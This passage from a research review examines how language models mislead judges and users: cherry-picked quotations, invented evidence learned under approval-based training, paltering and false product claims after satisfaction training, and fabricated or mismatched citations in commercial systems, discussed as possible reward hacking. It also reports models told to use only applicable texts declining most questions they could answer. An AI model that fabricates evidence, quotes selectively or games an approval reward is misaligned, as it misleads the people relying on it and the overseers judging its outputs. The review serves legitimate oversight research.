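In a typical failed consultancy, the consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have proved it wrong. The judge asked about contrary evidence but often got none. Khan and colleagues point out that the judge then can't tell whether the consultant has no such evidence or is hiding it. The judge's failure to extract key evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in about 16% of all consultancies, or roughly a third of those in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer.

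In the failed debates, the story often contained a passage that clearly proved the right answer or disproved one of the opponent's claims. The debater with the right answer wanted to show such evidence but chose another passage or repeated an old one. More skilful debaters could fix this. They would have more trouble with the 26% of mistakes (about 3% of all debates) where the right answer was hard to show with quotations. Some of these questions may resemble Case 2 in the log-odds model, where the evidence for the right answer is spread across many weak passages, but the categories don't separate them from other difficult questions.

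The team assigned the causes itself, knowing the right answers, and reports no measure of agreement between readers. It also examined only wrong verdicts. Debaters may have chosen equally poor quotations in many debates they won, so the 67% doesn't show how often poor quotations lead to mistakes.

More importantly for the question of displacement, the list has no category for quotations invented by the side arguing for the wrong answer. The analysis is good evidence that advocates with a quote tool mislead judges by withholding passages, but it can't show that the tool made them withhold more.

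### Training on approval without a quotation check

WebGPT's developers had warned that training on human approval would encourage cherry-picking. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, tested how such training affects people's ability to spot wrong answers. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered two-option QuALITY questions and wrote an argument for each answer it chose. The team trained this model with one of two reward models. One had learned from human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected on QuALITY arguments, and the other from public votes on general chatbot answers.

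The team then hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers from before and after training. Unlike the judges in a debate, they could read the story, but they had only three minutes per question. They earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one.

| Reward model learned from | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
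|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on QuALITY arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Votes on general chatbot answers | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points after training, although the model's accuracy hardly improved.

Wen and colleagues also looked at how the arguments misled people. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions became more convincing. In one argument about open-access publishing, it made up statistics and presented them as quotations, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. A string search would have caught the fake quotations. The model also picked out real fragments of the story that seemed to support wrong answers. Even evaluators who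 tried to verify these fragments against the passage had trouble recognizing that they were misleading.

The paper gives examples showing that both tactics were still used after training without a check. It doesn't count how often each was used, so it is unclear whether either became more common.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a more serious problem with the results. The reward models were never given the story, and scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. The model being trained received only the start of the story, because the code cut off the text after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their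 models learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

A model that has seen a tenth of a story also has little real text to quote, so the truncation may have encouraged it to invent evidence.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer Llama model, gave both the full story, and had the Llama model argue before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they left out part of the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or correct the other QuALITY experiment. They accept that optimizing for approval can create an incentive to mislead.

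The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that truncation is common in training software, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates human raters who don't have time to check long documents. Debate experiments hide the story from judges for a similar reason, but those judges see arguments from models that have read it.

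The same version includes the instructions for the corrected run, which used a quotation check. The team told the reward model to distrust any quotation without a verified label, and told the model in training that it would lose points for unverified ones. The run also used a better model and a reward model that could read the story, and answers became more accurate. The team reported rewards and accuracy, but not how often the model invented evidence or quoted selectively, so we can't tell what the labels contributed.

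### Partial truths can spread without a check

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, counted cases of paltering and unverified claims by an AI assistant in a simulated shop, where the assistant knows the products' features and the customer sees only their prices. They compared models before and after training for customer satisfaction. *Paltering* means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. Unverified claims assert something without evidence.

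Training increased paltering by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. When the product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the share of replies claiming it had that feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The assistant therefore used more falsehoods as well as more half-truths.

The half-truths (paltering) also became more harmful. The team estimated how much each tactic worsened customers' decisions, holding the other tactics constant. Before training, an unverified claim lowered a decision's score by 0.58 and paltering lowered it by 0.49, not a significant difference. After training, an unverified claim lowered the score by 0.53 and paltering lowered it by 0.89.

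An AI judge identified the tactics and agreed with the majority of human raters 70–90% of the time, but the raters often disagreed with one another about what counts as each tactic. The sizes of the increases are therefore less certain than their direction.

These results matter for displacement because no program was checking the assistant's claims. Training for approval can by itself make a model quote more selectively, so if this happens after training with a check, the check may not be the cause.

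### True statements about the wrong case

A true statement can also mislead because it concerns a different year, place or person. The string check can't catch this, as when Arnesen and colleagues' trained consultant attributed a real line of dialogue to the wrong character. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, measured how often such statements mislead AI models. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short texts. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the texts would be:

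- a true text that gives the wage on that date
- a true but out-of-scope text that gives the wage on 1 January 2016
- a false text that gives the 2016 wage as the wage for 2015

The last two point to the same wrong answer. The team tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, all without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model switched to that wrong answer, out of those it answered correctly without any text.

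| Texts shown | Out-of-scope text | False text |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading text alone | 29.3 | 75.4 |
| Correct text first, then misleading text | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Misleading text first, then correct text | 1.4 | 38.1 |

One model, OLMo 2, accounts for much of the first figure. The out-of-scope text misled it 72.8% of the time, compared with an average of 20.6% for the other five models.

If a perfect check made an advocate replace every false text with an out-of-scope one (complete displacement), the number of misled answers would still fall by more than half. Adding the correct text would then almost eliminate the rest. The correct text helped much less against false texts, especially when it came second. Checking evidence and letting an opponent respond may therefore work better together than either does alone, because an opponent can correct a true but misleading text more easily than a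 false one that comes first.

However, these texts are easier to recognize as misleading than much selective quotation. Each one states the date, place or person it is about, and nobody chose it to sway a particular judge. The correct text also settles the question in one sentence, whereas the evidence that a selective quotation omits may only weaken a conclusion. Larger models that reason before answering, though, might be harder to mislead than these six.

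In a separate task, the models recognised only 62.4% of the out-of-scope texts as not applying to the question. Even when they did recognise one, it led them to the wrong answer on 20.3% of the questions they could otherwise answer.

### Letting an opponent supply the missing evidence

The most thoroughly tested remedy for selective quotation is an opponent who can quote what the first advocate left out. In the debate experiments where judges could not see the story, they were usually more accurate after hearing two opposing debaters than after hearing a single consultant.

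The sentences that the agents picked can be compared with evidence that was not chosen to persuade. Perez and colleagues had an agent for each answer contribute a sentence, and people answered the question from this pool, which contained about a fifth of the passage. The table compares these pools with other ways of choosing what to show people.

| What people read | Accuracy on RACE | Accuracy on DREAM |
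|---|---|---|
| No passage | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Sentences from competing agents | 65.7–73.2% | 70.0–83.8% |
| Whole passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

Of the eight types of agent the ranges cover, five did better than the neutral selection on RACE, but only three did on DREAM. Competition was clearly better than giving no evidence, but a simple program with no side to argue for did about as well. It seems to matter how skilled the agents for the right answer are relative to the others. On DREAM, the best type was comparatively good at supporting right answers and poor at supporting wrong ones.

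Taking more votes from a judge doesn't make up for the lack of an opponent. When Khan and colleagues had their AI judge vote several times on the same debate, the majority verdict was 4 percentage points more accurate than a single verdict. In consultancies, where the consultant has no opponent, voting slightly lowered accuracy. Voting can cancel out random mistakes, but it can't recover a passage that the consultant never quoted. More questions helped a little. Over six rounds of consultancy, the AI judge became more accurate, but it also became harder to convince, whether the consultant was right or wrong.

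Even complete evidence doesn't guarantee a fair verdict on a contested claim. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave AI judges 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence, together with evidence for and against each one. Xu let the judges answer "conflicting", explained when to do so, told them not to pick a side in such cases and gave three examples. A panel of three judges still picked a side for 18.7% of the claims, and four newer judges, each working alone, did so for 21.3% to 48.0%.

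One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. The panel rejected the claim with an average confidence of 96%.

When Xu asked two of the judges separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, they said yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side. So they could often detect the conflict but didn't act on it. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels, and some may be wrong. The problem wouldn't show up in QuALITY debates, where the judge is supposed to pick a side because one of the two answers is always right.

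### Showing the text around a quotation

A quote tool already has the location of each verified quotation, so it could easily show the judge the surrounding sentences. In the Harwick report, the next sentence would have corrected the misleading figure. In Arnesen and colleagues' debate about the man and his girlfriend, the full sentence would have shown what was cut from the quotation. Nearby sentences might also have shown who was speaking in the dialogue that their consultant misattributed.

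This wouldn't help if the contrary evidence were several pages away, as it may be when a consultant hides it. A model trained with such a tool could also learn to pick quotations whose surrounding text is harmless.

No experiment has isolated the effect of showing judges the sentences around a quotation. In Parrish and colleagues' study, every judge who saw excerpts could open them in context, so there was no comparison group that saw excerpts without that option. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the whole passage and still found cherry-picked fragments hard to catch in three minutes. A few neighbouring sentences would take much less time to read, so a fair test would give some judges only the quotation, others the quotation and the sentences around it, and others the whole text, all with the same time limit.

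Telling the judge to watch for evidence that doesn't apply takes less effort, but it lowers accuracy. Wang and colleagues instructed their models to use only applicable texts and otherwise decline to answer. When the models saw only an out-of-scope text, they gave the kind of wrong answer it suggested 15.1% of the time, down from 29.3%. But they declined to answer 77.9% of these questions, up from 12.2%. This followed the instruction, although the models knew the answers. When the correct text was there too, their accuracy fell from 98.8% to 93.8%.

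### Rewarding the search for contrary evidence

The developers of WebGPT and GopherCite suggested training models to find evidence against a claim as well as for it, but neither team tested this. One way to do it would be to have a second model look for a passage that lowers the judge's confidence:

reward = judge's log-odds before the new quotation − judge's log-odds after it

Suppose a judge has read only that Harwick's passenger numbers rose by 30%, and is 90% confident that the tram line succeeded. If the second model quotes the correction and the judge's confidence falls to 20%, the log-odds drop from 2.2 to −1.4 and the model receives a reward of 3.6. A quotation that the judge has already seen, or an irrelevant one, receives a reward of about zero.

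This is a debate in which only the second model is trained, and it would have the same weakness. The second model gets more reward for casting doubt on a true claim than for admitting that there is no contrary evidence. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics critic stopped confirming correct solutions under a similar incentive. A quotation check would keep the second model from inventing objections, but not from quoting a passage that only seems to contradict the claim.

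He et al. came closest to testing a reward for contrary evidence by rewarding a fact-checking model for citing every labelled passage, including any that counted against a claim. But the model was not assigned a conclusion to defend, so it lacked that incentive to leave passages out.

### How to test for displacement

Adjali and colleagues' work on event extraction has part of the right design for an experiment on selective quotation, but the task didn't involve persuasion. They ran the same training with and without a reward for exact matches and counted both invented and missed phrases.

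To test for displacement, researchers would use models that argue for an assigned answer. They would start two training runs from the same model, with the same questions, judge and amount of training. In one run, a program would remove every unverified quotation before the judge reads the argument. Removing these quotations is better than labelling them because a judge may ignore labels. The researchers would then measure two rates in the original, unfiltered arguments.

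The first measure is the share of arguments with invented quotations. A quotation that doesn't match the story may just be a copying error, so Khan and colleagues used a rough rule to separate the two. They counted a quotation as fake if it was longer than seven words and shared no short word sequences with the story.

The second measure is the share of arguments that quote selectively. People who have read the whole text would mark the passages that matter for each question. A judge would read only the genuine quotations from an argument and give a verdict, then read the marked passages and give another. If the verdict changes from wrong to right, the argument was selective. The judge must not see the invented quotations at this stage, because a convincing enough one could keep the verdict wrong and hide the omission.

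The figures in this table are invented to show how to read the results.

| Training run | Arguments with invented quotations | Selective arguments | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Trained without the check | 50% | 35% | 60% |
| Trained with the check, no displacement | 5% | 35% | 35% |
| Trained with the check, partial displacement | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Trained with the check, full displacement | 5% | 70% | 60% |

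Selective arguments become more common in every run, as paltering did in Liang and colleagues' shop experiment. Only the difference from the run without the check is evidence of displacement. In the third row there is no difference, so the check has removed inventions without side effects. In the fourth, the model has replaced some of its inventions with selective quotations, but judges are still better off than without the check. In the last row, the check has not helped judges.

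Researchers would need to repeat each training run several times, because a model can pick up a habit by chance in a single run. They could then add an opponent to both versions and see whether the difference in selective arguments shrinks. QuALITY would suit this test because its stories are short enough for annotators to mark every passage that matters, and Arnesen and colleagues have already trained debaters and consultants on them.

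## Audits of citations in released AI systems

Developers of commercial chatbots and AI search engines publish little about the rewards they use in training, so researchers can only audit the output by collecting answers, opening the cited pages and comparing the two. An audit can measure how often citations fail and in what way, but it can't show that a reward caused the failures, because the product's search engine, its filters and the developer's hidden instructions also affect which sources appear and how the model uses them.

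### Four search engines in 2023

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) sent 1,450 queries to each of four early AI search engines. They measured citation recall and precision much as ALCE does, but with 34 human judges instead of an entailment model. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. They expected a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", so some of the omissions that lowered recall were harmless.

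The judges also rated from 1 to 5 how helpful and informative each answer seemed. They did this before they assessed the citations.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Across the four engines, citation precision and rated usefulness had a correlation of −0.96. YouChat had the worst citations and the highest usefulness rating, while Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest rating. Four data points are far too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that some engines copied from their sources. Copied text is nearly always supported by the page it came from but may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition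 drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. The engines whose sentences were closest to their sources tended to have the highest precision.

Copying the top search result had inflated scores on ALCE's citation metrics in the same way. In this case, though, it happened in a product, and nobody outside Microsoft knows whether training encouraged it. The audit also measured only whether readers could verify the statements, not whether the statements were true.

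### Three scores for each citation

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, carried out a much larger audit in March and April 2026. They put each of 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from medicine and law to bicycles, to ten models with web search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They told the models to give an accurate, comprehensive answer and didn't mention citations. They then downloaded the cited pages. The resulting dataset, CiteTrace, contains 761,495 citations that could be compared with their pages.

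OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classified the questions, pages and citations. From these labels, each citation received three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure:

- *Intent–purpose alignment* compares what the question asks for with what the page is meant to do. A sales page cited for a factual question fails. The failure rate was 5.1%.
- *Source suitability* compares the subject of the page with the type of publisher. On medical subjects, official institutions and research papers score 5 and blogs score 1. The failure rate was 27.1%.
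- *Answer–source fidelity* compares the text of the answer around the citation, usually one or two sentences, with the text of the page. The failure rate was 30.6%.

The first two scores come from fixed tables and depend on the kind of page, regardless of its content. A careful blog post by a doctor fails, while an outdated page from a health ministry passes. Wikipedia shares a category with discussion forums and gets the lowest score on medical subjects, although the Quote-Tuning team credited Wikipedia's reliability for their model's gain in truthfulness. The 27.1% therefore measures how often models cite risky types of source, not how often those sources are wrong.

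To validate the judge, GPT-4o-mini, three people independently labelled 200 examples for each of the five classification tasks. The judge's agreement with the majority label, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.79 and 0.88. Specialists also rated every cell of the two tables, and every value was less than two points from their consensus. The judge therefore applies the scheme much as people would. The team didn't test whether a low score means that a reader forms a false belief.

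### Mostly complete failures

The fidelity score has five levels, and only the lowest two count as failures.

| Level | Relation between answer and page | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| 5, supported | The page backs every claim | 61.2% |
| 4, amplified | The page backs the claims, but the answer omits an important qualifier | 7.1% |
| 3, contradicted | The answer reverses a claim or states a hedged one as certain | 1.1% |
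| 2, misattributed | The page has only loosely related evidence | 6.1% |
| 1, fabricated | The page backs none of the claims | 24.5% |

In this audit, 63% of the citations without full support are at level 1, where the cited page doesn't contain the claim at all. A reader could find this out by opening the page. Selective or slightly twisted use of sources would fall at levels 2 to 4, so it isn't the main problem.

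"Fabricated" is a misleading name for this level, however, because the page exists and the claim may be true. In one example, a model correctly described the layers of an image-recognition network but cited a tutorial that doesn't mention them. In another, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with COVID-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which imply 99.4% survival. The citation still received the lowest score because neither the percentage nor the answer's commentary appears on the page.

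The team's method of extracting citations may also have inflated this failure rate. Anthropic's and Google's systems report which passage of the answer a citation belongs to. For the other three companies, the team took two sentences around each citation marker, which may include a claim the citation wasn't meant to cover. This can't be the whole explanation, since Google's models also had a failure rate of 32%.

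The scoring is also lenient towards selective quotation. If the judge noticed the correction that the Harwick answer left out, it would probably choose level 4 or 3, and neither counts as a failure. The citation would also pass the other two tests, because an official report is a suitable source for a factual question. The 7.1% at level 4 is the audit's closest measure of selective quotation, but it covers only omitted qualifiers that appear on the cited page. If a model cites one study faithfully and ignores five that disagree, the citation still scores 5. The audit is therefore good evidence that blatant mismatches are common, but it can't show that they are more common than misleading omissions.

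### Faithful use and suitable sources

No model did well on both fidelity and suitability. The last column gives the share of each model's responses containing a citation that failed at least one of the three tests.

| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Citations per response | Responses with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 5.3 | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 12.7 | 89.5% |
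| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 6.8 | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 7.2 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.7 | 94.0% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 11.4 | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 8.8 | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 5.8 | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 9.0 | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.2% | 6.4 | 89.7% |

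Anthropic's Claude models stayed close to their sources but took about a third of their citations from blogs and social media. GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official institutions but often attached them to claims the pages didn't contain. Seo and colleagues call this a trade-off. The evidence for it comes largely from the two OpenAI models, because suitability failure rates among the other eight range only from 24.6% to 33.5%.

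The company accounted for 88–96% of the variation between models on the three scores, and models from the same company appear to share a search system. That leaves only five independent cases, so the inverse pattern could be a coincidence. The team suspects that the search system largely determines which kinds of pages a model cites, while the model has more influence on how faithfully it uses them. Perplexity's two models fit this idea. The one that reasons before answering had about half as many fidelity failures as the other, but nearly the same rate of suitability failures. In xAI's pair, reasoning made almost no difference to either kind of failure.

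The team says its data can't separate the effect of the search system from that of the model. Any effect of training rewards is even harder to isolate. A reward for faithful citation, combined with a search engine that returns many blogs, could produce the Claude pattern, but so could many other setups.

The audit also doesn't score whether the answers are true. In one example, all ten models correctly said that ordinary fish oil contains almost no vitamin A. Every citation from the Claude models was faithful to its page, while 80–100% of the citations from Google's and Perplexity's models failed.

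### Ninety or 96 per cent

The paper gives the share of users who encounter a misleading citation as up to 96% in its abstract and up to 90% in later passages. Both figures are shares of responses, not users, because the team sent all the questions itself. The per-model rates in the last column of the table range from 71.3% to 96.1%, so 96% is the right figure for the worst model. Four of the ten models are above 90%, so "up to 90%" seems to be a mistake.

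Even the correct figure makes the problem sound worse than it is, because it counts every response in which a single citation fails a single test. An answer with twelve good citations and one blog post about a medical subject is included. Long answers with many citations almost always fail by this standard. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations failed on fidelity, but it averaged 12.7 citations per response, and 62.9% of its responses contained at least one such failure.

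The team describes all its rates as lower bounds because it couldn't download the pages for 36.8% of the citations, and many of the missing pages were forums and blogs. This argument only partly holds for suitability, since research papers and official reports in PDF format were often missing too. The argument also doesn't show that the missing citations were less faithful to their pages.

### Fake citations before and after post-training

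CiteTrace covers only pages that exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is about references to works that don't exist, and whether training causes them. Developers first train a *base model* to continue text, then *post-train* it to act as an assistant. Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and continues with training on preferences and other rewards. Some developers of open models publish a copy, called a checkpoint, after each stage.

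Naboulsi tested twelve checkpoints from four stages of three model families (Tülu 3 in two sizes and OLMo 2). The models answered 900 questions from memory. In each of three fields, US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine, 100 questions asked for well-known works, 100 for real but rarely cited works, and 100 for works that don't exist. An answer counted as fabricating if at least one of its citations was fake, and as honest if it had no citations.

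On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated share of answers with a fake citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% after the final stage of training. Base models gave fewer fake citations because they rarely cited anything. The OLMo 2 base model included a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the finished version.

Most of the increase in fabrication came from learning to imitate example answers, before training on preferences began. Across all the questions, the odds of fabrication were ten times those of the base models after supervised fine-tuning, and 17 times after both later stages. This timing is another reason to doubt that rewards alone explain the increase.

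Changing the prompt while keeping the model fixed had the clearest effect. When the prompt asked for at least two academic citations, fabrication rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models. In base models it fell by 8.3 points, to under 1%, mostly because they stopped citing. A prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

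Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, which reduced the difference to 41.5 points. One of them, the base model of Qwen2.5-72B, also fabricated more when asked for citations. The increase in post-trained models hardly changed, at 39.8 points.

### A failed prediction and a preference for quantity

If rewards cause fabrication, post-training should increase it most steeply for obscure but real works, which a model probably can't recall but for which it could make up a convincing reference. Naboulsi registered this prediction before running the experiment, but the rise was about as steep for obscure works as for well-known ones. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size with twelve checkpoints, and an 83% chance with fifteen. With fifteen, the estimated rise was slightly less steep for the obscure works.

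In another experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a reward with no information about whether cited works exist would favour models that fabricate more. The reward came from a small preference model trained on surface features of the citations: their number, whether their format looked right, and whether the authors and journals sounded plausible. In tests on a model family not used in its training, it scored the post-trained answer above the base model's answer 85.8% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, barely above chance.

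The preference was therefore almost entirely for more citations, and realistic-looking details had very little effect on it. Public voters in *Search Arena* had also favoured answers with more citations. The result shows that a reward based on this preference model would favour models that fabricate citations. No developer used it to train the checkpoints in the study, so whether their actual rewards had the same effect is not established.

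Naboulsi's conclusion on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The behaviour looks like reward hacking because models asked for sources give answers that appear better sourced, though many of the sources are fake. But a simpler explanation doesn't require the model to have exploited a reward. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model told to name two sources when it can't look anything up will often invent them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train the same model with different rewards, for example with and without a penalty for fake citations.

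The exact rates are also uncertain. An AI judge with web search decided most of the cases, and when the author, working alone, hand-checked a sample, 12 of the 60 citations the judge had called fabricated were real. Database checks had also wrongly counted some citations as real, and correcting for this raised the main effect from 33.5 to 47.8 points without changing its direction.

The study included a label for counting real works cited for claims they don't support, but the judge never used it. The results therefore can't show whether models that invent fewer sources misuse real ones more often.

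### What a check on existence would catch

Checking whether a source exists takes little effort and works well for web links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links from ten commercial systems. Between 5% and 18% didn't open, and 3–13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, so these probably never existed. On a second set of questions, GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, but GPT-5.1's links were twice as likely to be dead.

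Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that tests links and looks for archived copies, so the models could replace bad links before finishing their answers. The share of dead links, which had ranged from 4.9% to 16.0%, fell to under 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it. A smaller model used the tool but kept suggesting addresses that the tool had already rejected.

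The archive lookup matters for excellent sources whose websites no longer work. In CiteTrace, GPT-5 cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment months after its website had gone offline. A reward that only tested whether links open would have penalised this citation and accepted a link to a sales page.

Citations that pass an existence check can still point to the wrong source. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had AI agents research unsolved biomedical questions using scientific databases. Only 0.7% of the agents' 4,863 citations didn't lead to a real paper. Of those that did, an AI judge found that 15.9% led to a paper that didn't support the claim, while a judge from a different model family found 10.6%. One agent gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine and named the right trial, but gave the reference number of a study of eye disease. The PubMed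 database assigns these numbers largely in sequence, so a number invented at random will often belong to a real paper.

If training had rewarded these agents for the share of their citations that exist, they would already have scored 99.3%, and replacing the eye study with the right paper would not have raised that score. An existence check would also have accepted every citation that failed on fidelity in CiteTrace, because each led to a page the team had opened and read.

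The effect would also depend on how the reward counts citations. A model could maximise a reward for the share of its citations that are real by citing one familiar page. A bonus for each real citation would encourage the model to add more real citations, relevant or not, as would the preference for quantity that Naboulsi found. These are predictions from the formulas, since none of the audits tested a model trained on such a reward.

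The audits can't show whether models have already moved from inventing sources to misusing real ones. In 2023, about a quarter of citations in the four search engines didn't support their sentence, and in CiteTrace 30.6% failed on fidelity. But the two audits used different questions, kinds of judges and definitions of support, so the difference between these figures doesn't establish a trend. To measure a trend, researchers would have to put the same questions to successive versions of a model and check whether each cited source exists and supports the claim.
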